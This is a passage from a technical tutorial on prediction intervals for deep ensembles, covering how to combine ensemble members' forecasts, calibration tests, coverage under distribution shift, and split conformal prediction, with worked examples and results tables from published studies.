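
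Schulz and Lerch also tested the methods on real data, using networks that corrected a conventional weather model's forecasts of wind gusts over Germany for 0, 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. They trained 100 networks of each type for each lead time and repeatedly drew smaller ensembles from them. For the normal-output and smooth-curve networks, the mixture improved the score by up to 1.6%, and quantile averaging improved it more. These percentages are much smaller than in the simulations, partly because nobody knows the true distribution of wind gusts, so the comparison is with a perfect forecast that knows the outcome.

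The fitted versions of quantile averaging scored best on the wind data, but the versions with a fitted shift were also the most biased. Gusts were slightly weaker in the test data than in the validation data, so the fitted shift was somewhat out of date.

Schulz and Lerch concluded in 2022 that quantile averaging is often better than the mixture. The published version, *Aggregating Distribution Forecasts from Deep Ensembles* (Schulz, Köhler and Lerch, 2026), reaches a more cautious conclusion. It adds seven ways of generating the members, and nine benchmark datasets alongside the wind data and the two simulations. Overall, the mixture and plain quantile averaging each performed better about equally often for the normal-output and smooth-curve networks. Quantile averaging performed better in three out of four cases only for the histogram networks, whose predicted distributions were more often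 too wide.

The mixture was better when the members' intervals covered too little, and quantile averaging was better when they were calibrated or too wide. On the Boston house prices, for example, ten normal-output networks trained on resampled data were far too confident. Their mixture was calibrated, but quantile averaging corrected only a little of the overconfidence. The mixture also did best on the protein and wine datasets, while quantile averaging was more often the better method on larger datasets.

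In four of the seven ways of generating members, a single trained network produced all of them through random dropout or random draws of the weights, so many of these ensembles were not deep ensembles in the usual sense. These cases favoured quantile averaging more clearly than separately trained networks did. For an ordinary deep ensemble, the choice should therefore depend on the coverage of single members' intervals on held-out data. The better starting point is the mixture if their nominal 95% intervals contain 85% of the outcomes, and quantile averaging if they contain 95% or more.

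Neither study included the median of quantiles, so the evidence for it comes mainly from collections of different models, such as the COVID-19 forecasts.

### How many members are enough

In the 2022 simulations and the wind study, most of the improvement came with the first 10 members and little came after 20. The published version used at most 20 members. Ensembles of two achieved almost half of the best observed improvement, and ensembles of eight achieved about 90%. Each further pair of members added one or two percentage points. Schulz and colleagues recommend 10 members.

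A simple calculation gives similar numbers. Averaging M members removes a fraction 1 − 1/M of the variance of their individual errors, which is 50% for two members, 80% for five, 90% for ten and 95% for 20. Five members are therefore a reasonable choice when training takes a lot of compute, and ten are better when it takes little.

The number of members also affects the width of a mixture. The variance between members, computed by dividing by the number of members, is on average only half the variance of their own errors with two members and 90% of it with ten. Schulz and colleagues found that the mixture's intervals widened noticeably up to about ten members and then stayed almost constant. Adding members to a small mixture should therefore widen its intervals somewhat as well as make its centre more accurate, so users should check the coverage again.

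A precise estimate of the spread s takes more members, because with ten members s is still uncertain by roughly a quarter.

### Ensembles that predict the ends of the interval

Some networks skip the distribution and output only a lower and an upper end. Pearce, Zaki and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, train them with a loss that expresses the goal directly, which is to make the intervals as narrow as possible while keeping the required coverage. For a batch of n training examples and a nominal level of 1 − α, this quality-driven loss is

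average width of the intervals that contain their outcome + λ·n/(α(1 − α))·max(0, (1 − α) − coverage)².

The factor λ sets the importance of coverage relative to width. The second term is zero when coverage is at or above the nominal level. With 100 examples, a nominal level of 95% and a coverage of 92%, it is about 1.9λ. The width term leaves out intervals that miss their outcome, so shrinking them further does not reduce the loss.

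Coverage is a count of the targets that fall inside their intervals, so a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't alter it. Gradient descent would therefore respond only to width and keep shrinking the intervals. Pearce and colleagues solved this by replacing the count with a smooth approximation. An older method multiplied width and coverage instead of adding them, so its loss was lowest when every interval had zero width, and networks occasionally learned such intervals.

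A single network trained in this way accounts for noise but not for model uncertainty, so Pearce and colleagues train an ensemble. Averaging the members' ends would amount to quantile averaging, which ignores disagreement. They therefore add a margin:

lower end = average of the lower ends − 1.96·(their standard deviation),

upper end = average of the upper ends + 1.96·(their standard deviation).

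*Tube Loss* (2024), which proposes a different loss for training interval ends, also describes the individual networks as accounting for the noise and the margin as accounting for model uncertainty.

On ten benchmark datasets, Pearce and colleagues' intervals were about 10% narrower on average than those of a deep ensemble with variance outputs, and their coverage was closer to the target.

Salem, Langseth and Ramampiaro (2020), in *Prediction Intervals*, object to this way of combining the ends. They found that the published formula uses the standard deviation, but the accompanying code divides it by √M, which gives a standard error. In the running example, with a noise standard deviation of 2, the formula gives 10.7 ± 6.60 and the code gives 10.7 ± 5.12. Both add the margin for disagreement to the half-width for noise. Independent errors partly cancel, so their variances should be added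 instead, which would give √(3.92² + 2.68²), or ± 4.75. Salem and colleagues point out that both versions cover too much if the members' intervals have the right width and are only shifted relative to one another.

Their alternative is a mixture. Each network outputs a central value as well as the lower and upper ends of an interval. For each member, they fit a split normal distribution, which joins the left half of one bell curve to the right half of another with a different standard deviation. The fit places 2.5% of the probability below the member's lower end and 2.5% above its upper end. They then average the fitted distributions and use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the result as the final interval. This interval can be asymmetric, and a member far from the others keeps its share of the probability.

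Salem and colleagues applied both combination methods to the same ensembles of five networks. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with their average width in brackets, in units of the outcome's standard deviation. The margins in the margin column are calculated as in the code, using the standard error.

| Dataset | Single network | Split normal mixture | Averaged ends with margin |
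|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 85% (1.22) | 95% (1.58) | 97% (1.82) |
| Concrete | 86% (0.79) | 94% (0.99) | 96% (1.14) |
| Power | 94% (0.79) | 95% (0.80) | 96% (0.85) |
| Protein | 93% (2.03) | 95% (2.12) | 97% (2.31) |
| Yacht | 76% (0.07) | 94% (0.12) | 96% (0.13) |

On all ten datasets in the study, the mixture gave narrower intervals than averaging the members' interval ends and adding a margin. Its coverage was between 94% and 100%, compared with 76% to 98% for single networks. Mixing should help when single networks cover too little, because it widens the intervals. It widened them most on Yacht, where single networks did worst, and hardly at all on Power, where their coverage was almost right.

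The split normal mixture had narrower intervals than an ordinary deep ensemble with variance outputs on six of the ten datasets. The deep ensemble was narrower on Energy, Kin8nm and Naval without losing coverage. It was also narrower on Boston, but covered only 88% there.

Some of the benefit came from more reliable training. With the original quality-driven loss, training often failed because the interval's lower bound rose above its upper bound or the loss stayed high. On the protein data, Salem and colleagues had to repeat 22 training runs to get 25 usable networks. After they added a penalty for bounds that cross or exclude the central value, they didn't have to repeat any runs.

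The split normal mixture needs a separate fit for every member and every input, which can be slow. *PIVEN* (2020), a study of networks that predict an interval together with a single value, left it out of its comparisons as impractical for large image datasets. Salem and colleagues had already noted that the fits can run in parallel, which they said makes the waiting time negligible. They also suggest training the networks to output the parameters of the split normal distribution directly, which would make the fits unnecessary.

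## Testing whether the intervals are calibrated

The basic test for every method is to count how many held-out outcomes fall inside their intervals. A few dozen cases would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found, where nominal 80% intervals contained only 20% of the outcomes, but detecting smaller gaps takes far more cases.

### How many cases the coverage test needs

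With 200 held-out cases and a nominal level of 95%, about 10 outcomes will fall outside their intervals if coverage is 95%, and about 20 if it is 90%, though the count varies by chance. A tester who rejects the intervals after 17 or more misses will wrongly reject intervals with 95% coverage about 2% of the time and correctly reject those with 90% coverage about 79% of the time. The second figure is the power of the test, and testers usually want at least 80%.

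In his guide for computational chemists, Pernot also arrives at about 200 cases for this comparison. Telling 95% coverage from 94% or 96% takes more than 2,000 cases. A normal approximation that gives about 200 for the first comparison gives 3,500 to 4,000 for the second. Detecting 45% coverage in nominal 50% intervals takes about 800 cases, because a proportion near 50% varies more by chance than one near 100%.

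It helps to report a confidence interval for the coverage itself. If 190 of 200 outcomes fall inside their prediction intervals, the true coverage could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. Pernot recommends Wilson's formula for this and warns against the textbook one, coverage ± 1.96·√(coverage·(1 − coverage)/n). If all the outcomes fall inside, the textbook formula gives a margin of zero, even though 20 out of 20 doesn't prove that the true coverage is 100%.

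These numbers assume that the cases are independent. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) include a dataset of 45,351 sensor readings from jet engines, with many readings per engine. They split the data by engine, because a model predicts new readings more easily for engines it has trained on. The number of engines therefore matters more for the test than the number of readings.

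Coverage close to 100% shows that the intervals are too wide but not by how much. Pernot suggests also dividing the average width of the intervals by the width of the range that contains 95% of the errors. He applied this to two published models of uncertainty for chemical reaction rates. Both had 99.5% coverage, but one model's intervals were too wide by a factor of up to eight and the other's by a factor of at most two.

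### Right on average, wrong for particular inputs

Intervals can have nearly the right overall coverage even if their coverage is wrong at almost every predicted value. Pernot shows this with 1,000 artificial cases in which the errors have a standard deviation of 0.01·(1 + V²), where V is the predicted value and runs from −2 to 2. The standard deviation is five times as large at the ends of this range as in the middle. He gives every case the same interval, based on the average standard deviation. The overall coverage is 93%, close enough to the intended 95% that a test on 200 cases would usually miss the difference. But near V = 0 the interval is 2.3 times as wide as it should be and contains practically every outcome. At the ends it is less than half as wide as it should be and contains about 64% of outcomes.

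Adjusting the overall width doesn't solve this. When Pernot replaced the intervals with ones taken from the quantiles of the errors, overall coverage was right at the 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% levels but still wrong in most parts of the range.

To find such failures, a tester can group the cases by predicted value, estimated uncertainty or one of the inputs, and check calibration within each group. *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification* (Pernot, 2023) distinguishes consistency, which is calibration among cases with similar uncertainty, from adaptivity, which is calibration among cases with similar inputs. Neither property guarantees the other, so the choice of grouping matters.

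Pernot's example is a neural network that predicts the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. Its developers had already corrected its uncertainties with held-out data. Across 13,885 test molecules, the average squared scaled error was 0.96, close to the ideal value of 1. Grouping the molecules by uncertainty showed a problem only among the 980 or so with the largest uncertainties. But grouping them by mass showed that the uncertainties were too large for molecules lighter than about 125 daltons and slightly too small for the heaviest. They were also too large for molecules with few atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. A chemist who works mainly with light molecules would get needlessly wide intervals, and neither the overall check nor the check by uncertainty would reveal it.

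Group checks need a lot of data. Ten groups of 200 require 2,000 cases, and each group is only large enough to detect a gap of about five points. For the average squared scaled error, Pernot recommends at least 100 cases per group, or about 1,000 if the errors have heavy tails. Testing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of rejecting correct intervals, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. A steady trend across neighbouring groups, like the one with molecular mass, is therefore better evidence of a problem than a single bad group. Small groups can also all pass because the tests are weak, so Pernot advises testing the overall calibration separately.

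Even a group check averages over many inputs. Measuring coverage at a single input requires repeated simulations with a known true function, like those Sluijterman and colleagues ran for Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles. With 200 repetitions of a five-member ensemble, this means training 1,000 networks. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) points out that the need for a known function severely limits this approach on real problems.

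### Scores that combine coverage and width

Coverage and average width are two separate numbers, so it can be unclear which of two methods is better. The interval score, also called the Winkler score, combines them. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the score for one case is

width + (2/α)·(distance from the outcome to the nearer end, if the outcome lies outside).

Lower scores are better, and for 95% intervals the factor 2/α is 40. In the running example, the standard recipe gives an interval from 6.1 to 15.3, and the spread alone, 10.7 ± 1.96·s, gives one from 8.0 to 13.4. If the outcome is 9.5, both intervals contain it, so their scores are their widths, 9.2 and 5.4. If the outcome is 14, the narrow interval misses it by 0.6 and scores 5.4 + 40·0.6 = 29.4, while the wide one still scores 9.2.

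The factor of 40 makes the correct interval score best on average. Raising the upper end by a small amount d adds d to the width, but reduces the penalty by 40d whenever the outcome lies above the end. These effects balance when the outcome lies above the upper end in 2.5% of cases (1 in 40). The same argument applies to the lower end.

Intervals can get a good interval score without being calibrated, since the score also rewards accurate predictions. In one of the comparisons by Lawal and colleagues, a set of boosted decision trees had the best average rank on the interval score because its intervals were narrow, even though its nominal 95% intervals contained only 81% of outcomes.

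Wibbeke and colleagues compared 13 such measures on ensembles of five networks with variance outputs, trained on 16 real and 10 artificial datasets. The measures formed two main groups. The interval score, the continuous ranked probability score and the Gaussian negative log-likelihood ranked the datasets in much the same order as plain prediction error. Measures that compare predicted with observed frequencies or error sizes gave a different order, sometimes nearly the reverse. On one real dataset, the first group rated the ensemble highly reliable, while the second gave it the worst rating of the 16.

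To find out which measures detect miscalibration, Wibbeke and colleagues generated perfectly calibrated predictions and multiplied all the standard deviations by 0.9. The second group of measures nearly always detected the change, but the first group generally did not, because those scores change little near their best value. With normal errors, multiplying by 0.9 lowers the coverage of 95% intervals to 92% but raises the average negative log-likelihood by only 0.012.

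Wibbeke and colleagues recommend two measures, both of which have drawbacks for ensembles. The expected normalized calibration error sorts cases into bins by predicted standard deviation, then compares that standard deviation with the root-mean-square error in each bin. This sorting causes trouble when the standard deviation comes from only a few members. The coverage width-based criterion multiplies the average width by a penalty when coverage is below the nominal level. The penalty at least doubles the result as soon as coverage drops below 95%, so with a few hundred cases the ranking of methods can depend on chance. For most users, coverage with its confidence interval, average width and the interval score are enough.

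### A variance check for small ensembles

Many published ensembles report only a mean and a spread. To test these without building an interval, Pernot divides each case's error by its estimated standard error, s/√M, and computes the variance of these ratios over all cases. For an exactly known standard error the variance should be 1. For a standard error estimated from M members, it should be

(M − 1)/(M − 3),

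provided that the assumptions behind the t-interval hold and the mean has no error other than the members' own. This is 2 for five members, 1.4 for eight and 1.29 for ten. With three members the variance is infinite, so the check can't work.

The expected value is above 1 because the ratio has s in its denominator, and the average of 1/s² is larger than 1/σ² even though the average of s² is σ². For example, if s² were half of σ² in half of the cases and 1.5 times σ² in the rest, σ²/s² would be 2 and 0.67, with an average of 1.33. For normal outputs, (M − 1)s²/σ² is a sum of M − 1 squared standard normals, and the average of one divided by such a sum is 1/(M − 3). Multiplying by M − 1 gives the formula. A tester who expected 1 from an ensemble of five would conclude that correct standard errors were 1.41 times too small.

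Shared error and noise raise the variance quickly. If R is again their combined variance relative to σ², its expected value becomes (1 + M·R)·(M − 1)/(M − 3). With five members and R = 9, that is 92 instead of 2. To test whether the outcome behaves like one more member, the tester would divide by s·√(1 + 1/M) instead, and the target would again be (M − 1)/(M − 3).

The variance check is less reliable for ensembles of five members or fewer. With five members, the t-distribution has four degrees of freedom, and its tails are so heavy that a few extreme values dominate the sample variance, which converges very slowly. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, therefore prefers to count how many scaled errors lie within ±1.96. If the scaled errors follow a t-distribution rescaled to a variance of 1, this share is within half a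 percentage point of 95% for any number of degrees of freedom above three. For five members, 1.96 on the rescaled distribution corresponds to 1.96·√2 = 2.77 on the original one, almost exactly the t-multiplier of 2.78.

Pernot tried this on 33 sets of predictions for material properties, made by random forests with corrected uncertainties. The tails were too heavy for a reliable variance check in 16 sets, but only 10 sets were unsuitable for the coverage check. Eighteen of the remaining 23 passed, and the other five had a coverage of at most 97%. This softens his earlier warning against turning a standard deviation into an interval, but only for the 95% level, because the range of one standard deviation either side contained too many outcomes in all 33 sets.

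### Why sorting by spread misleads

With few members, even a perfect ensemble fails if we sort the cases by spread and check whether the ratio of error to spread is right at each level.

Suppose that every case has the same σ and five members, so that s differs between cases only by chance. Over all cases, the variance of the ratios is 2, as it should be. It is 5.6 among the fifth of cases with the smallest s and 0.5 among the fifth with the largest. The nominal 95% t-intervals contain the true value in about 80% of cases in the first group and nearly all in the second. Grouping cases by s can therefore make the ensemble look overconfident about some inputs and too cautious about others, even though all the inputs are equally difficult and a new ensemble would put different cases in each group.

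Pernot found the same effect in simulations with five and ten members. When he sorted cases by spread, he rejected uncertainties that were correct by construction. He found no problem when he sorted the same cases by predicted value, because the predicted value doesn't depend on whether s happened to be small. For ensembles of fewer than 30 members, he recommends first checking the overall variance against (M − 1)/(M − 3), then repeating the check in groups of similar predicted value. The problem is smaller when members also output variances and noise makes up most of the total variance, since the average of the v_i varies much less by chance than s² does.

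### Ranking errors and giving their size

An uncertainty estimate can help identify which predictions are likely to be worst, or it can predict the size of the errors. A prediction interval needs an estimate of how large the errors will be.

To test whether the uncertainties rank the predictions by likely error, Pernot discards the most uncertain predictions step by step and recomputes the mean absolute error of the rest. If the error keeps falling, the ranking works. Multiplying every uncertainty by ten would not change the result, so the test cannot show whether the uncertainties are the right size. The correlation between uncertainty and absolute error has the same limitation. Even with perfectly calibrated uncertainties, it was only 0.49 for Pernot's artificial data, because a large standard deviation often goes with a small error.

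The table shows four sets of published predictions that Pernot reanalysed.

| Predictions | Source of the uncertainty | Variance of scaled errors | Expected | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation enthalpies, method AIQM1 | Eight networks | 59 | 1.4 | Useful |
| Formation enthalpies, method ANI-1ccx | Eight networks | 4.3 | 1.4 | Useful |
| Drug binding energies | Five simulation runs | 120 | 2 | Very weak |
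| Formation heats, method mBEEF | Ensemble of physical models | 1.28 | 1 | None |

The formation enthalpies are the molecular energies discussed with the t-interval, where the variances suggested that the eight networks shared errors. Pernot divided by the spread because the original study had. Dividing by the standard error of the mean would have made both variances eight times higher. Yet the correlations between spread and absolute error were 0.37 and 0.42, not far below the 0.49 that perfect uncertainties would give. Discarding the 20% of predictions with the largest spread lowered the average error sharply, but discarding more lowered it only slowly. The spread therefore identified many of the worst predictions but ranked the rest poorly. This was good enough for the original purpose of finding outliers and suspicious laboratory values.

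Binding energies measure how strongly a potential drug attaches to its target. Five runs of the same simulation agreed closely with one another but far less closely with experiment. Correcting a linear trend in the errors reduced the variance from 120 to 57, and also allowing for uncertainty in the experiments reduced it to 3.5, still above the expected 2. Discarding the cases with the largest spread hardly reduced the average error.

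For the mBEEF predictions, the variance of the errors divided by their predicted uncertainties was 1.28, with a standard uncertainty of 0.20. That is compatible with the value of 1 expected under correct calibration, but when the predictions were grouped by uncertainty, the variance ranged from 0.5 to 3. Discarding the most uncertain predictions didn't lower the average error. The method sets its average uncertainty to match the average error, which doesn't help identify the difficult cases.

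The three chemistry methods with variances far above the target probably miss it for the same reason. Pernot explains in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry* (2022) that the largest errors in this field often come from approximations built into the method. All members or runs share these errors, and a larger reference dataset doesn't reduce them.

### When the data change

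The tests so far assume that the held-out cases resemble those on which people will use the ensemble. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, examined what happens when the two differ. For each of 12 image datasets, they adjusted the 90% intervals of five methods until exactly 90% of the outcomes in a validation set fell inside, then measured coverage on test images.

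In one task, networks counted the cells in microscope images. When the test images were like the training images, the intervals from ensembles of five networks with variance outputs contained close to 90% of the true counts. When the training images contained 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, coverage fell to about 59%. If the test counts were spread evenly, about half of the images lay within the training range. If coverage was still 90% for that half, it was only about 27% for the other half.

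None of the five methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real-world datasets. Coverage was 82% to 89% on two datasets where the training and test images differed little. It was 60% to 80% when predicting the volume of a heart chamber. The training images for that task showed hearts at the end of a contraction, and the test images showed them just before one, when the chamber is fuller.

Gustafsson and colleagues also tested single networks that made no prediction when an image's internal features looked unlike those of the training images. On the cell counts, where the change was easy to recognize, the networks made predictions for 54% of the images, and coverage rose from about 54% to 89%. On the heart images, which are real data, they made predictions for 71%, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

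Recent tests on numerical data have found the same weakness. Lawal and colleagues used seven engineering datasets and set three levels of difference between the training and test data. In the easiest setting, they split the data at random. In the moderate one, the test data overlapped with the training data but were skewed towards one end of a variable such as temperature. In the hardest, the test data came from conditions absent from the training data, such as concrete older than any in the training set, a new type of engine fault or a new season.

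The table gives the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals for four methods that always return an interval. The last column is the average interval width in the hardest setting, as a share of the range of outcomes.

| Method | Random split | Moderate change | Moderate change, worst subgroup | Hardest setting | Width, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks with variance outputs | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
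| One network with dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
| Boosted trees with a normal output | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |

Under a moderate change, coverage averaged 91% but was 81% in the worst subgroup. For three of the datasets, the subgroups were bands of the variable that changed, and coverage was lowest in the band furthest from the training data, where an engineer most needs the interval.

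In the hardest setting, the ensemble's typical error rose from 5% of the range of outcomes to 36%. If errors of that size were normally distributed, the intervals would need to be wider than the entire range, but they were only 41% as wide. The members disagreed more where their errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65 between interval width and absolute error. The ensemble therefore ranked its errors well but underestimated their size.

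This is because the predictions of these networks continue in straight lines outside the training data, and the members' disagreement grows only if their lines happen to diverge. Sometimes the lines predict well. For the heating needs of buildings with more glass than any in the training data, the ensemble predicted 24.5 on average, and the true average was 25.4. Tree-based models stayed at 22.8, the value they had learned for the most heavily glazed buildings in that data. But on average over the seven datasets, the ensemble's errors were among the largest of all the methods.

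Two other 2026 studies support this picture. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* covers two tabular datasets. When the data changed, the variance between members grew more in a deep ensemble than in dropout or BatchEnsemble, which needs less compute and whose members share most of their weights. Predictions with a larger uncertainty also had larger errors. *SteelAgent*, which predicts the strength of steel with boosted trees, shows how large the failure can be. On data from a source not used in training, its nominal 90% intervals had a coverage of about 38%, a shortfall of 52.4 percentage points.

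A random test split cannot reveal any of this. In one of the datasets of Lawal and colleagues, a model estimates carbon monoxide levels from the readings of a cheap air sensor in an Italian city. On held-out hours from before December, the nominal 95% intervals of all four methods they examined month by month contained 93% to 97% of the outcomes. From December to March, the ensemble's intervals contained between 77% and 84%. A better test holds out whole engines, sites, sources or seasons, chosen to differ from the training data in the way that future cases will.

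## Adjusting the interval with held-out data

Held-out outcomes can correct the width of the intervals as well as test it. The cases used for the correction are called the calibration set. The final test needs different cases, because intervals adjusted to fit one set of outcomes will look good on that set even if they do badly on new cases.

### One factor for every spread

The simplest correction multiplies every spread by the same factor c. To find c, the user divides the absolute error of each calibration case by that case's spread. Suppose the ensemble in the running example has nine calibration cases.

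| Case | Absolute error | Spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

If the errors are normal with standard deviation c·s, the calibration outcomes are most probable when c² is the average of the squared ratios. The squared ratios add up to 47.8, so c² is 5.31 and c is 2.30. For the five outputs with a mean of 10.7 and a spread of 1.37, the 95% interval with the normal multiplier is 10.7 ± 1.96·2.30·1.37, or 4.5 to 16.9. Without the factor c, it would be 8.0 to 13.4.

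A single scaling factor is enough if the spread is wrong by the same proportion everywhere. It can't change which inputs get the widest intervals or move an interval's centre. If all predictions are 2 too high, the factor widens the intervals on both sides, although only the lower end needs to move.

The factor can't correct the shape of the error distribution either. In Young and Keshav's biomass study, the scaled errors of the ensemble without variance outputs had a standard deviation of 10.3, so c would be about 10. But 82.3% of the outcomes already lay within three of the original standard deviations, which is only 0.29 of an enlarged one. Well over 82% of outcomes would therefore lie within one enlarged standard deviation, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. A few enormous scaled errors made the factor this large. The same thing happens on a small scale in the table, where case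 8 contributes 42% of the sum of squares and c would be 1.86 without it.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction avoids this problem by using a rank instead of an average. The word "split" refers to the division of the data into a training part and a calibration part. For a nominal level of 1 − α and n calibration cases, it works as follows:

1. Train the ensemble on the training part, and don't change it afterwards.
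2. For every calibration case, divide the absolute error by the spread.
3. Sort the ratios and call the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest one q. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. For a new input, report centre ± q·s.

For an 80% interval from the nine cases, (9 + 1)·0.8 = 8, so q is the eighth smallest ratio. The sorted ratios are 0.5, 0.75, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5, so q is 3.0. The interval in the running example is 10.7 ± 3.0·1.37, or 6.6 to 14.8. It would be the same if the largest ratio, from case 8, were 450 instead of 4.5.

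The recipe works equally well with the median in the centre, without an adjusted multiplier, as long as the calibration errors are also measured from the median. The spread can have either M or M − 1 in its denominator, because multiplying every spread by a constant divides q by the same constant, and the two cancel when q multiplies the new spread.

### Why the coverage holds

The only assumption in the proof is that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This holds, for example, if they are all independent draws from the same source. Since the ensemble is fixed, each case's ratio depends only on that case, so the n + 1 ratios are also exchangeable.

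Suppose for simplicity that no two ratios are equal. The new case's ratio is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Let k be ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The new outcome lies inside its interval exactly when its ratio is no larger than q, the k-th smallest calibration ratio. This happens when the new ratio takes one of the first k places among all n + 1, and the probability of that is

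k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up to get k can raise the coverage above 1 − α, but by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise the coverage further but cannot lower it.

The derivation doesn't involve a normal distribution, a t-distribution or the number of members. Dewolf (2024) emphasizes in *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* that results of this kind also don't require a large sample. The calibration errors include both noise and the error that all members share, so neither causes difficulty.

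The same argument about ranks gave the coverage of the range from the lowest to the highest member, but there it required the outcome to behave like one more member. Here it only requires the calibration cases to resemble the new ones, which a user can often arrange by drawing them at random from the same data. The guarantee is lost if the calibration cases were also used to train the members, decide when to stop training or choose between designs, because the errors on those cases are then too small.

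### Whole functions as cases

In operator learning, a network turns one function into another, such as a fluid's initial state into its state at all later times. Each case then has thousands of outcomes, one per grid point, and neighbouring points have similar errors, so the points are not exchangeable cases.

Matlia, Moya and Lin (2026), in *Conformalized Quantum DeepONet Ensembles*, solve this by treating a whole function as one case. They pool the ratios from all points of K calibration functions and use the r-th smallest as the threshold. To prove a bound, they imagine each of the K + 1 functions in turn as the new one. Leaving out one function's ratios can't lower the r-th smallest of the rest, so each threshold is at least as large as the r-th smallest ratio across all K + 1 functions. Averaged over the functions, the share of covered points is therefore at least r divided by the total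 number of points in all K + 1 functions. The new function is exchangeable with the others, so the bound also applies to its expected share of covered points.

With many points per function, the lower bound on coverage is about (1 − α)·K/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration functions. For a nominal 95% interval, the bound is 86% with 10 calibration functions and 94% with 100, however fine the grid is.

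Deng, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ensembles of 20 networks in *Randomized neural operator for parametric PDEs with fast training*. They kept the hidden layers' random starting weights and fitted only the output weights, using least squares, so training a whole ensemble took between 5 and 89 seconds. The table shows results for nominal 95% intervals with 300 calibration functions. The widths are in the units of each solution, so they aren't comparable between rows.

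| Equation | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Burgers (a simple model of shock waves) | 94.7% | 0.0013 |
| Darcy (flow through porous material) | 95.5% | 0.0009 |
| Navier–Stokes (flow of a fluid) | 95.5% | 0.066 |
| Backward heat (recovering earlier temperatures) | 94.7% | 0.019 |

In *Two-Step MV-DeepONet*, Nie, Wang and Liu (2026) measured the intervals before and after calibrating them on 200 functions. The task was to predict how a substance spreads and reacts over time. Their networks also predict variances, so the standard deviation they rescaled includes more than the disagreement between members.

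| Nominal level | Coverage before | Width before | Coverage after | Width after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.0160 | 89.2% | 0.0051 |
| 95% | 99.4% | 0.0190 | 94.2% | 0.0070 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.0250 | 98.4% | 0.0134 |

Here the original intervals were too wide, and calibration multiplied their width by 0.32 at the 90% level, 0.37 at 95% and 0.54 at 99%. The errors had heavy tails; if they had been normal, the three factors would have been equal. A single factor fitted at the 95% level would therefore have left the 99% intervals about a third too narrow.

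Nie and colleagues also calibrated an older design. Its nominal 95% intervals covered 95.3% of outcomes but were 2.9 times as wide as those of the new design. Calibration brings both designs close to the same coverage, but it can't make a poor model's intervals narrow.

### Coverage on average

The guarantee applies to a new case drawn at random, so coverage can differ between kinds of case. Suppose that the errors have a standard deviation equal to the spread in half of all cases and four times the spread in the other half. With normal errors and a large calibration set, the 95% threshold is q = 6.58. The intervals then cover almost 100% of outcomes in the first half and 90% in the second, which averages to 95%. The intervals in the first half are 3.4 times as wide as they need to be for 95% coverage.

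*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that this limitation is unavoidable. A method that guaranteed 95% coverage at every input, for any distribution of the data, would have to return the entire number line as its interval.

The user can achieve coverage within a few groups defined in advance, such as houses in each city, by computing a separate q for each group. The proof then applies within each group. Every group needs enough calibration cases of its own.

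### When the spread is tiny or uninformative

A spread close to zero causes problems both in computing q and in building new intervals. An error of 0.5 with a spread of 0.001 gives a ratio of 500. If more than a few percent of the calibration cases have ratios like this, q becomes enormous and all other intervals become far too wide. If only a few cases do, q stays moderate, and a new case with a spread of 0.001 gets an interval with almost no width.

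Deng and colleagues replace any spread below 0.00000001 with that value, and Matlia and colleagues add a small constant to every spread. A tiny constant prevents division by zero, but only a constant comparable to the typical error would widen an interval that is too narrow. As the constant grows, the intervals approach a fixed width for all inputs. The user can choose the constant by comparing interval scores on further held-out cases.

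If the spread is unrelated to the error, the coverage guarantee still holds but the intervals are wider than necessary. For example, if all inputs are equally difficult, all errors are normal, and the spread of a five-member ensemble varies only by chance, the ratios of error to spread follow a rescaled t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. With a large calibration set, the 95% intervals are on average 33% wider than intervals of constant width. The extra width falls to 12% with ten members and 5% with 20. Dividing by the spread is worthwhile only if real differences in difficulty between inputs reduce the average width by more than this.

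Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, compared the two options on real time series, using deep ensembles of 15 networks and a nominal level of 90%. Their score is the interval score with an added penalty when coverage is clearly too low, divided by the range of the outcomes. Lower scores are better. The table shows the results for a recurrent network, which reads a series step by step.

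| Series | Constant width: coverage | Constant width: score | Scaled by spread: coverage | Scaled by spread: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, weekly | 90% | 0.48 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Mixed, daily | 87% | 0.35 | 93% | 0.26 |
| Financial, monthly | 85% | 0.75 | 88% | 0.61 |
| Solar power | 90% | 0.58 | 91% | 0.51 |
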